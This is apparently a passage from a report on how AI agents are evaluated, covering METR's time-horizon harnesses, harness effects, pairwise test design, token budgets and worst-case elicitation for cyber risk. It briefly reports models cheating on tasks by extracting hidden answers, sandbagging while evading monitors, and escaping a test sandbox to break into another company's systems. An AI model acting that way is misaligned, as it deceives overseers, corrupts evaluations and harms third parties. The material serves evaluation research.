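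METR chooses from roughly the same harnesses each time, but its choice depends on the model. It first tries a new model on a small group of development tasks, where it picks a harness, which may be ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the larger set of test tasks. Keeping the two groups of tasks separate matters because an evaluator who picked whichever harness scored highest on the test tasks would partly be picking the luckiest one. The 1,000 or so runs should take about a day, but because of broken infrastructure and human review of suspicious successes, the work takes at least one or two weeks.

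OpenAI cites METR's estimates as a proper use of a standard set, because METR uses the same tasks, scoring, curve-fitting and small group of harnesses for all the estimates it reports together.

### Moving the whole set to new software

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which changed two things at once. METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and it moved from Vivaria, its own software for running tests, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems, and three models on the new tasks in both. OpenAI's o3 appears in both comparisons (time horizons in minutes):

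| o3 | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

o3's time horizon seems to be 17% shorter in the new software on the old tasks, and about 3% longer on the new tasks. The uncertainty intervals overlap heavily, so chance could explain most of this, but METR also compared scores task by task, which is a more sensitive test. By that measure, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better on the old tasks in Vivaria, the old software, while the other three models showed no clear difference. METR suspects that Vivaria's harness or prompts elicited slightly better performance from those two. Even a faithful move to new software can therefore change results for some models but not others.

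The new tasks changed the estimates more than the new software did. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of an early GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old suite and is 59 times GPT-4's on the new one. Dividing GPT-5's new estimate by GPT-4's old one gives 25, which is wrong for both suites. An evaluator who changes a fixed set therefore has to *re-baseline*, which means running older models again in the new setup.

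METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models. Some were no longer publicly available, others were too far from the frontier to be worth the effort, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different harness for calling tools. METR's trend line for the years before 2023 therefore combines old estimates with new ones. A provider comparing its own models has an advantage because it can keep running them after they are retired.

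### METR's check against commercial harnesses

A common complaint about METR's numbers is that nobody deploys ReAct or Triframe, while Anthropic and OpenAI put great effort into Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR tested this complaint by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then comparing the results with its earlier runs of Opus in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. To see whether chance could explain the differences, it randomly resampled its data many times and recalculated the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything the evidence favors Triframe.

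METR also checked whether a larger token budget would help the commercial harnesses. Raising the budget for Opus in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million barely changed a preliminary estimate of the time horizon. Judging from the logs, the problem seems to be that both products mainly serve people who check in on the work, and METR's tasks have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help to a nonexistent user, and Opus in Claude Code used most of a limited number of queries in a script that never printed the results.

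This is decent evidence that a plain harness was adequate for those two models, but weak evidence about smaller differences between harnesses. The METR researcher who ran the test doubts that the GPT-5-Codex model, which OpenAI trained for its harness, would improve the time horizon by more than a factor of two. But a factor of two is large when a provider is deciding whether its model is dangerous. METR (2026) also warned in January that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models, so the test could easily have missed a real 30% advantage for Claude Code. The better plain harness also depended on the model, with Opus doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe in METR's preliminary runs.

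### Shared settings beyond METR

Researchers at Princeton University lead the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which applies the same idea more broadly. Its founding study in 2025 covered 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000, less than $2 a run. Anyone can use its software, so a research group that wants to add a model pays for the runs but doesn't have to rebuild the tests.

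HAL runs some benchmarks with more than one harness, so its results show what locking in one harness would have done. Zhang and colleagues report HAL's figures for a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a harness built for repairing code, and 34% in HAL's general-purpose agent. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower in the general-purpose agent, so Claude leads by 22 points in either harness, but neither score would support a claim about how many bugs GPT-5 can repair. The drop isn't the same for every model, since o4-mini lost nearly 48 points.

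Governments have tried to agree on test settings too. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public bodies that study advanced models, ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The July exercise tested agents, with one strand on leaks of sensitive information and fraud and another on cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the main lesson about method was that small changes in the design of an evaluation can significantly change its results. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, and results from an exercise like that are comparable only if the members agree on the small settings as well as the harness.

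Small differences in settings can easily slip into a study meant to hold everything constant. Starace (2026) published the plan for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* in advance, then ran five models through three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as finding facts on the web and reading files. One harness was ReAct, one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one wrote a full plan before executing it. ReAct kept a web browser from its standard implementation while the other two had a web search tool, so any gap between ReAct and the others could reflect the control loop, the tools or both. A software defect also crashed many runs of Anthropic's models, mostly in the two more structured harnesses. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst harness was 14 points with crashes counted as failures and 28 points with the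 affected runs excluded.

The number of attempts per task should also be fixed. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports 6,390 runs, in which one ReAct agent attempted 71 hacking puzzles ten times with each of nine models. With ten attempts, an evaluator can distinguish a puzzle that a model solves reliably from one that it solved once by luck.

### Why a fixed harness can compare models without measuring them

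The formula from the previous section, f(m, h) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h), makes it plain why HAL's two harnesses could agree on the difference between two models and disagree on everything else. Subtract the scores of models m₁ and m₂ in the same harness *h*:

f(m₁, h) − f(m₂, h) = [α(m₁) − α(m₂)] + [γ(m₁, h) − γ(m₂, h)]

When two models are compared in the same harness, the overall average and the harness's main effect β(h) cancel, so a harness that lowers every model's score by 34 points doesn't affect the comparison. Only the interaction between model and harness remains, and it can be large enough to reverse the models' order, as it did for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands and PI.

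Whether a locked harness ranks models correctly therefore depends on how far apart their scores are. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard on which six leading models span only 4.9 points in one standard harness, while moving Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Code raises its score by 9.5 points. Rankings of models that close together are not very reliable. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 harnesses and more than 70 configurations, in which the order of the agents stayed stable even where predictions of absolute scores failed. The two findings are compatible if the score gaps between agents in Ndzomga's study were mostly larger than the interaction effects.

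Trends over time can tolerate even more error. If a harness understates every model's time horizon by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart moves down but its slope stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, varied METR's assumptions about human completion times and found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were much less stable, rising by 28 to 47% when failed human attempts were counted.

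That analysis did not vary the harness, which could distort the trend more if its error grows as models improve. METR's doubling time of 131 days implies about 5.6 doublings in two years. If ReAct halves the time horizon of today's model but did not affect that of a model released two years earlier, the true number would be 6.6, for a doubling time of about 111 days. Starace's results give some evidence that harness error can grow this way. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but on the harder GAIA tasks the strongest Claude model gained the most from a structured one.

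A fixed set is a good way for a provider to check whether a new model does much better than an older one that the provider already understands well. It does not measure the ceiling or the usage-weighted average.

### Missing features, ageing and tuning

A reference harness fails most directly when it lacks a feature that improves a model's performance. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks for hacking tests when the harness used compaction. An omission may also favour one company's models. In Starace's study, the harness with a planner, an actor and a rater beat ReAct on the harder tasks for Claude models but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini. Gemini did best with the harness that wrote a full plan first, well ahead of ReAct, while GPT-5.5's scores in the three harnesses were within about 6 points of each other. An evaluator who used only ReAct would have understated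 the abilities of Claude and Gemini more than those of GPT-5.5, and the results would not have shown this.

Fixed sets also become outdated, and METR's did so quickly. The enlarged suite dates from January 2026. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the newest models solved almost everything in it. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

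In June, cheating nearly made this method unusable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in its ReAct harness, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested there. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of these estimates robust. METR also believes that a harness's prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate measured in a reference harness may not hold in other harnesses.

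In November, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Open-ended tasks take longer to saturate, but people have to judge the results, and judges are harder to hold constant than a scoring script.

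Harnesses become outdated, as tasks do. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic kept redesigning parts of Claude Code as its models improved. A harness frozen in 2024 may compensate for weaknesses that current models no longer have.

Developers can also train toward a fixed set, intentionally or not. *How to game the METR plot* points out that at one time only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range of lengths that decided a frontier model's score, so solving one or two more would noticeably raise its time horizon. Most of them were hacking puzzles and machine learning work, which AI companies train for anyway. The essay does not accuse anyone of targeting the chart, and the score can rise faster than general ability without anyone doing so. METR keeps its tasks private and requires companies that host open models for it not to store the data. That prevents models from memorising the answers,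 but developers can still train them on similar problems.

A published harness can become a target in the same way. If a provider trained its next model inside its own reference agents, the reference scores would probably rise faster than its customers' results. The provider could guard against this by keeping one or two harnesses out of training and replacing them from time to time, but it would need to re-baseline after each replacement.

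### Choosing the set by design

METR uses its reference harnesses largely for historical reasons. A provider could instead choose a set deliberately by listing the features that might matter (which engineers call *factors*), giving each a few options (*levels*), and picking combinations that cover a wide range of those options.

Suppose a provider lists five factors with four levels each:

- control loop: simple loop, plan first, propose and rate (as in Triframe), or a lead agent with subagents
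- tools: shell, shell and browser, shell and file editor, or all three
- full context window: stop, drop the oldest text, compact, or keep a notes file
- budget: 1, 4, 16 or 64 million tokens
- time limit on each command: none, 5 minutes, 30 minutes or 2 hours

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A *covering array* for pairs is a list of runs in which every level of every factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. Testing from such a list is *pairwise testing*. If each pair appears equally often, the list is also an *orthogonal array*. For these five factors 16 runs are enough. No shorter list could work, because two factors alone have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels. These are the first eight runs of one such array:

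| Run | Control loop | Tools | Full context | Budget | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple | Shell | Stop | 1M | None |
| 2 | Simple | Shell, browser | Drop oldest | 16M | 2 hours |
| 3 | Simple | Shell, editor | Compact | 64M | 5 min |
| 4 | Simple | All three | Notes file | 4M | 30 min |
| 5 | Plan first | Shell | Drop oldest | 4M | 5 min |
| 6 | Plan first | Shell, browser | Stop | 64M | 30 min |
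| 7 | Plan first | Shell, editor | Notes file | 16M | None |
| 8 | Plan first | All three | Compact | 1M | 2 hours |

Runs 1 to 4 combine the simple loop once with each tool set, context policy, budget and time limit. Runs 5 to 8 do the same for planning first, and the remaining eight runs for the other two control loops. The five factors form 10 pairs, each with 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 160 combinations. Each run covers 10 of them, so the 16 runs cover all 160 exactly once.

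Covering every pair of options costs little even on the larger menu of 221,184 configurations from the beginning of this reference. Its six harnesses and four budgets form 24 pairs, so at least 24 runs are needed, and a good covering array should not need many more. At $294 a run, 24 runs cost about $7,000. Changing one choice at a time would take 23 runs and cost nearly as much, but would test almost no combinations.

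Using only 16 runs limits what the provider can learn from the results. The scores give it just enough information to estimate an overall average and 15 main effects, three for each factor, with none left for estimating interactions or noise. If run 7 scores badly, the provider knows that a planning agent with an editor, a notes file and no time limit did poorly, but not which feature caused it. To find out, it has to change that run one feature at a time.

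Commercial harnesses fit this scheme poorly. Codex comes with its own loop and compaction, so a provider can't freely combine that loop with another context policy. An evaluator can include such products whole, as levels of a single factor called "harness", but then learns less about why they differ.

### Evidence from software faults

The case for stopping at pairs comes from software testing research at NIST, the US standards agency. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), went through reports of real failures and counted how many conditions had to occur together to trigger each one. If a medical device fails whenever the dose is zero, that failure needs one condition, and one that occurs only when the dose is zero and the battery is low needs two. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated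 number of conditions.

| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No failure in these four systems needed more than six conditions. Testing all pairs of conditions would have triggered 97% of the medical failures but only 70% of the web server failures. Triggering at least 96% in all four systems would have required testing combinations of four conditions. These figures may slightly overstate how many failures small combinations trigger, because they count only failures that somebody noticed, and a fault that needs seven conditions at once may never occur in use.

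Some of the agent failures in the previous section look easy to catch with a pairwise array. A run can stall when it has no time limit and a command never exits, and every pairwise array includes several runs with no time limit. The GPT-6 Astra run that got through a CAPTCHA is harder to catch because it needed web access, a harness that told the model to continue after it had stopped, and permission to install software. A pairwise array covers three-way combinations only by chance. The 16-run design covers 160 of the 640 three-way combinations, and covering all of them takes 64 runs.

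### Testing only the extremes

Drug regulation has an older shortcut, called *bracketing*, for manufacturers who must show that a medicine sold in several strengths and bottle sizes stays stable on the shelf. Under Q1D, a guideline that the international drug-standards body ICH adopted in 2002, the manufacturer may test only the extremes and assume that the products in between are at least as stable as the worse extreme. For tablets of 50, 75 and 100 mg in bottles of 15, 100 and 500 ml, a full study of three batches has 27 arms. Testing only the weakest and strongest tablets in the smallest and largest bottles takes 12.

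The tested products must really be the extremes, and the manufacturer has to justify this. Some factors in a harness might qualify. A bigger token budget usually helps an agent, so results at 1 million and 64 million tokens would probably bracket those at 4 and 16 million. The number of tools doesn't qualify, because the best number may lie somewhere in the middle, where testing the extremes would miss it. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. Control loops have no order, so they have no extremes to test.

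### Where the analogy with software breaks down

The failures in the NIST counts mostly recur whenever the same conditions do, so one run of each combination is enough. Agents' results vary more from run to run. If a rerun changes the result on roughly 13% of tasks, the score on a 63-task benchmark has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points between runs. Even if all 16 configurations in the array were equally good, the highest and lowest scores would typically be about 11 points apart, so a provider that investigated the lowest-scoring configuration would often find no real weakness. Running each configuration four times and averaging the scores would halve the standard deviation but take 64 passes of the benchmark instead of 16. The array reduces this problem for main effects, because each level appears in four different runs and the provider can average over them.

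The list of factors is a bigger difference. A tester of medical devices can read the possible settings off the control panel, whereas a new tool or protocol for agents may appear after the provider has drawn up its array. Adding a sixth factor with four levels raises the number of runs only from 16 to 19, but knowing that the factor belongs on the list is harder. Few people would have thought of a default time limit on shell commands as a factor before Li and colleagues found what happens in PI without one. Logs of failed runs are probably the best source of factors.

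A covering array is also the wrong tool for finding the most a model can do. Spreading runs widely suits software testing, where one failure is enough to reveal a bug. But a model's best performance may depend on one particular combination of all five factors, and a 16-run array has only a 1 in 64 chance of including any given one of the 1,024 configurations. On average, it would include fewer than one of the best 51 (the top 5%). A provider could use the 16 runs to see which levels tend to do well, combine those levels into a new configuration, and improve it further, but it would then no longer be testing a fixed set.

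## Testing for the strongest performance within a set budget

A provider that fears one particular outcome, such as a model that can take over a company's network without help, can search for the most capable configuration. It builds the strongest setup that a determined attacker could plausibly build, runs the model in it on dangerous tasks, and compares the score with the level it considers dangerous. If even this setup stays below that level, every weaker integration does too, so testing one integration covers all 221,184 on the imagined menu for that danger. No other method saves so much testing, but the conclusion may be wrong if the search misses a stronger setup.

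### What the argument assumes

Write M(B) for the ceiling within a budget B and T for the danger threshold. By the definition of a ceiling, every configuration *c* that costs no more than B satisfies

f(c) ≤ M(B)

so if M(B) is below T, then f(c) is below T for all of them. That much is logic. But nobody can observe M(B). A provider observes only *m*, the highest score among the setups it tried, and to get from *m* to a claim about its customers' systems it has to make some assumptions.

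The provider assumes that its search came close to the ceiling. With T at 50% on Terminal-Bench 4, testing Claude Opus 5 only in PI would have cleared the model by almost 20 points, although it scored above T in OpenHands. The provider therefore needs a margin between *m* and T. It also assumes that its budget at least matches the attacker's, and that a system that solves fewer of the test tasks is never more dangerous than one that solves more.

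Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* offers a way to check the first two assumptions. Redwood, an AI safety research group, uses the term *human-bounding elicitation* for work that puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of a model by building harnesses for it or fine-tuning it. A red team takes the adversary's place, and whether the limit holds depends on how the team's labour and skill compare with the adversary's. In Redwood's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the terrorists combined and are probably more skilled, so the terrorists probably can't achieve anything the contractors can't.

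No red team can outdo everyone who publishes harnesses and fine-tuning methods on the internet. Redwood replies that the red team can read those publications too, and so stays ahead of the terrorists who rely on them. This reply is less convincing when thousands of people attack independently, because only one of them has to succeed, and the red team has to anticipate the cleverest or luckiest.

A model may also deliberately underperform in a test on its own, which is called *sandbagging*. Redwood treats ruling this out as a separate problem, *generalization-bounding elicitation*. Redwood thought that the models of the time were not capable enough to sandbag selectively, in which case good prompting of a version without refusal training would be enough. That assumption is no longer safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when OpenAI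 pushed it to evade its monitors, though this does not show that Astra is inclined to do so. Redwood's stronger remedy is to fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others, which works only if a model that would sandbag on the test tasks would also sandbag during the training.

### Building the setup

The provider begins by describing the attacker, such as a ransomware gang of four experienced programmers who can spend $50,000 on computing over three months. The money limits the number and length of their attempts, and the three months limit how often they can improve their harness. Skill is harder to specify. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that attackers differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques and in whether they know enough about the subject to write good prompts and judge the output.

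Attackers also differ in the skills and equipment they already have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which mid-2025 models did not significantly affect whether people completed a multistage procedure. A state laboratory with trained staff and equipment might gain more from the same models. The provider therefore has to set T for each kind of attacker, because a score that is harmless for novices can be alarming for experts.

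The next step is to build harnesses and improve them on development tasks. AISI's checklist starts with a baseline and a pilot study. Researchers then fix the worst failures, make sure the tools work, try prompting techniques until none improves performance further, and record which ones worked and which failed. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so a provider that skips this work is in effect testing an older, weaker model.

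The provider then freezes the best harness and, as METR does, runs it on tasks that the provider did not use in development, so that lucky results in development don't inflate the score. In a safety test, though, held-out tasks can also understate the danger. A real attacker can spend weeks adapting a harness to the one network it wants to enter, while the provider has not adapted its harness to any of the held-out tasks.

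A model that refuses a task fails it regardless of skill, so refusals need separate treatment. For the most sensitive biology tests, OpenAI reports results from versions of Astra without refusal training. For others, it counts every refusal as a success, which gives a deliberately high estimate. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% without this adjustment and 90% with it. OpenAI's warning level was 80%, so Astra exceeded it only when refusals were counted as successes.

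The number of attempts matters too. If ten attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. At a true rate of 1%, ten attempts would most likely all fail. But if an attempt costs $50, the gang can afford 1,000 and should expect about ten successes.

### Raising the budget

The provider's last step is to raise the token budget and check whether the score levels off. The best-known measurements come from *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, a corporate network with 32 steps and an industrial control system with 7. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. The operator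 needed no technical sophistication to get this gain, since even an attacker who doesn't know how to improve a harness can let it run for longer.

Newer models also got further on the same budget. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 completed steps on the corporate network and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. The best single run at any budget reached step 22.

Performance in these tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling added about the same amount. AISI, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the rise is exactly logarithmic, each fivefold increase adds 12.5 points:

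| Token budget per attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 17.5% |
| 50 million | 30% |
| 250 million | 42.5% |

Suppose the danger threshold is 40% and the provider stops at 50 million tokens. It records 30% and clears the model, although on this curve the model crosses the threshold at about 180 million. While scores are still rising with budget, a score is only a lower bound on what a larger budget would produce. The provider's conclusion still holds if the attacker can't afford more tokens than it tested, but in hacking the attacker usually can. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average and never as much as $60. Even at the top price, an attempt with 180 million tokens would cost about $220. The limit reflects what AISI can spend over many tasks and repeats, and a criminal could spend more on a single target.

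AISI uses much smaller budgets to compare models. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI sets a cap of 2.5 million tokens when estimating how long a hacking task models can complete. Without the cap, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, models would succeed so often that AISI could no longer estimate that length reliably. The cap is sensible for tracking a trend, but a provider would be wrong to treat the capped estimate as the limit of what a model can do.

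A model has not necessarily reached its limit when its scores stop rising with a larger budget. An agent might find a password in the first hour and need it in the sixth. If the harness drops the oldest text when the context window fills up, the agent loses the password and may spend the rest of its budget looking for it again. Compaction can preserve the password, which helps explain why GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on OpenAI's cyber ranges. AISI also gave its agents a compaction tool for the 50-million-token runs, and they solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Without the tool, scores might have levelled off earlier because of a limitation that any competent attacker could remove.

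More computing can even lower a model's performance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine AI companies' safety practices, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on Google's hacking tests in Deep Think, its mode for extended reasoning, than without it. A provider that tested only Deep Think would have missed the stronger result. The strongest performance within a budget is the best result from any option the budget allows, including those that use less computing.

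It is uncertain how far the pattern extends beyond hacking. AISI notes that METR's results suggest scores may not keep rising with budget for all software tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* describes an AISI study in which larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, with notable gains in software development as well as hacking. A provider therefore has to plot performance against budget separately for each danger it tests.

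### Cost per success

An attacker who can try again doesn't care much about the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt costs *k* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so a success costs k/p. Compare two setups:

- 40% success at $600 an attempt costs 600 / 0.4 = $1,500 per success
- 10% success at $100 an attempt costs 100 / 0.1 = $1,000 per success

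With only $600, the attacker can make one attempt in the strong setup, with a 40% chance of success, or six in the weak one, each with a 10% chance. The six attempts give a 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, chance of at least one success, so the weak setup is more dangerous at this budget. A provider that ranked the setups only by success rate per attempt would have chosen the wrong one as its worst case.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that the attacker can tell when one has worked, and that failure costs only money. In practice, defenders may notice a failed attack. Suppose they notice one failure in five and then shut the attacker out for good. An attempt in the strong setup succeeds 40% of the time and is discovered 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.2), so the attacker eventually gets in with probability 40 / 52, or 77%. For the weak setup, the probability is 10 / 28, or 36%. The strong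 setup is therefore much more dangerous against an alert target. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.5 system card that it scored the model's attacks on web applications by the average success of single attempts, partly because defenders can look for repeated attempts.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, proposed cost per success as a standard measure, and AISI computed it at a range of budgets. On difficult tasks, cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew. The same happens in the example in the table above. If every attempt uses its whole budget, the model needs about 116 million tokens per success with 1.2-million-token attempts, 37 million with 3-million-token attempts, and 167 million with 50-million-token attempts. Very short attempts are inefficient because they almost never succeed, and very long ones because they mostly prolong runs that had already gone wrong.

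The lowest point on that curve is a reasonable guess at what an attacker trying to save money would do, and it's an inexpensive place for a provider to start testing. It doesn't replace testing at larger budgets, because many short attempts might never solve the tasks that AISI's agents solved only after 10 million tokens.

### What providers promise and what they report

The main frameworks commit providers to real effort, but only in general terms. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, revised in April 2025, as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. But in an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". Reasoning effort is only one setting among many, so a test at its maximum gives no upper bound on what a better harness or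 a longer run could add. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, so the rules may change soon.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a more specific promise from one company, which commits to using fine-tuning, multi-agent setups, prompt optimization and whatever tools will maximise performance, and to extrapolating its resources to those of the relevant attackers. The reviewers scored this 75%. They wanted to know which resources the company assumed attackers would have, and how much computing it would spend on fine-tuning. Without those details, nobody outside the company can check whether its testing budget matches the attackers' resources.

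The Future of Life Institute looked at what companies reported in practice, in system cards and related documents up to early June 2026. It listed the elicitation techniques for each company's main model:

| Company and model | Larger budgets or repeated attempts | Harness with tools | Condensed history | Version with fewer or no refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | yes | yes | – | yes |
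| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | yes | – | – |
| Meta, Muse Spark | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | – | – | – | yes |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | – | – | – | – |

A dash means that the Future of Life Institute did not list the technique, but the company may still have used it. OpenAI, for example, did study compaction with GPT-5.5. The institute grades how clearly companies explain their elicitation, so a company could score well by clearly describing a weak effort. Reporting has still improved at some companies. In the previous edition, the institute found nothing on elicitation for Meta's Llama 4.

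Even the better reports leave out a lot. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared provider reports, including those on Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a checklist for chemical and biological tests. None gave full details of its elicitation or specified what result would have changed its conclusion. The Future of Life Institute also found no mention, at any of the nine companies, of hiring independent experts to check internal dangerous-capability tests. Readers mostly have to trust that the companies searched thoroughly for the strongest performance.

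OpenAI applied this argument to GPT-5.5. Its framework rates a model "Critical" if, for example, the model can develop working attacks on many well-defended real systems without human help. To rule this out, OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 for days against widely used software such as browsers, using a research harness that pursued many lines of investigation in parallel. OpenAI then checked the findings independently. GPT-5.5 found credible memory flaws but never produced a complete working attack. According to OpenAI, the model's main weakness was judging which leads deserved more work.

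This was a serious search, and it gives far better evidence than a benchmark score in a plain harness. But AISI tested the same model and found its scores still rising at 50 million tokens on narrow tasks and at 100 million on cyber ranges. Human attackers could also supply the judgment that GPT-5.5 lacked. The definition of Critical excludes human help, so the test may support OpenAI's classification without showing what a skilled gang could do with the model.

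The argument gave no such reassurance for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out Critical capability, and by the release in September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at that level. Once the strongest setup crosses the threshold, the argument no longer justifies leaving the other integrations untested. The provider knows that some of them may be dangerous but not which ones, so it has to rely on safeguards that work in all of them.

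### When an outside harness does better

In August 2025, the security firm XBOW reported that GPT-5 showed more hacking ability in XBOW's harness than in OpenAI's tests. XBOW sells automated security testing, so it had a commercial reason to show that its software added something. The comparison also can't isolate the harness's effect unless both companies used the same tasks, budgets and scoring.

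The claim is still plausible, because later studies found that harnesses can make a large difference. Outsiders would have found it hard to judge at the time. OpenAI had said that it used scaffolding, prompting and custom training where relevant, but the Future of Life Institute noted that it hadn't said in which tests. The practical lesson for a provider is to include specialist firms' harnesses in its search, because a criminal who can get hold of one doesn't need the skill to build it.

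### Objections

Better harnesses will appear after release, so the strongest performance found today will be exceeded. Redwood accepts this and proposes dividing deployment into short periods in which conditions hardly change, and repeating elicitation for each one. That works as long as the model stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can add safeguards or withdraw access if a later round reveals a problem. A provider can't take back published weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so it would have to forecast years of improvements by other people before release. It is hard to see how anyone could do that with confidence.

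Changes to the model itself raise the same problem. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that Anthropic's model completed the 32-step corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed the industrial range. AISI found that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A provider that judged the newer checkpoint by the earlier one's results would have wrongly concluded that it could not complete the industrial range.

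The search is also expensive. At $10 of computing per attempt, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks cost $10,000, and if performance rises logarithmically with the budget, each further gain costs more than the last. A provider can save a good deal by extending only the runs that don't solve their task within a small budget. Engineers' time for building harnesses probably costs more than the computing, but it's still small next to the $65 million needed to test every configuration.

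Strong tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they took information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS concludes from such failures that safe tests should not perfectly reproduce real systems. This limits how realistic the strongest setup can responsibly be, and the provider has to allow for the difference between the test and real systems when it interprets the score.

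A third complaint is that testing the worst case exaggerates ordinary risk. AISI says that its ranges lack active defenders and carry no penalty for setting off alarms, and that it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as a forecast of damage. The exaggeration matters less when the score is low, because a model that fails against an undefended network is unlikely to succeed against a defended one. It is a problem for models that score above the threshold, since the provider may then restrict thousands of harmless integrations because of what an expert could do in one. To avoid that, the provider needs information about actual use, which testing the strongest setup cannot supply.

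### Harms that do not peak in the strongest setup

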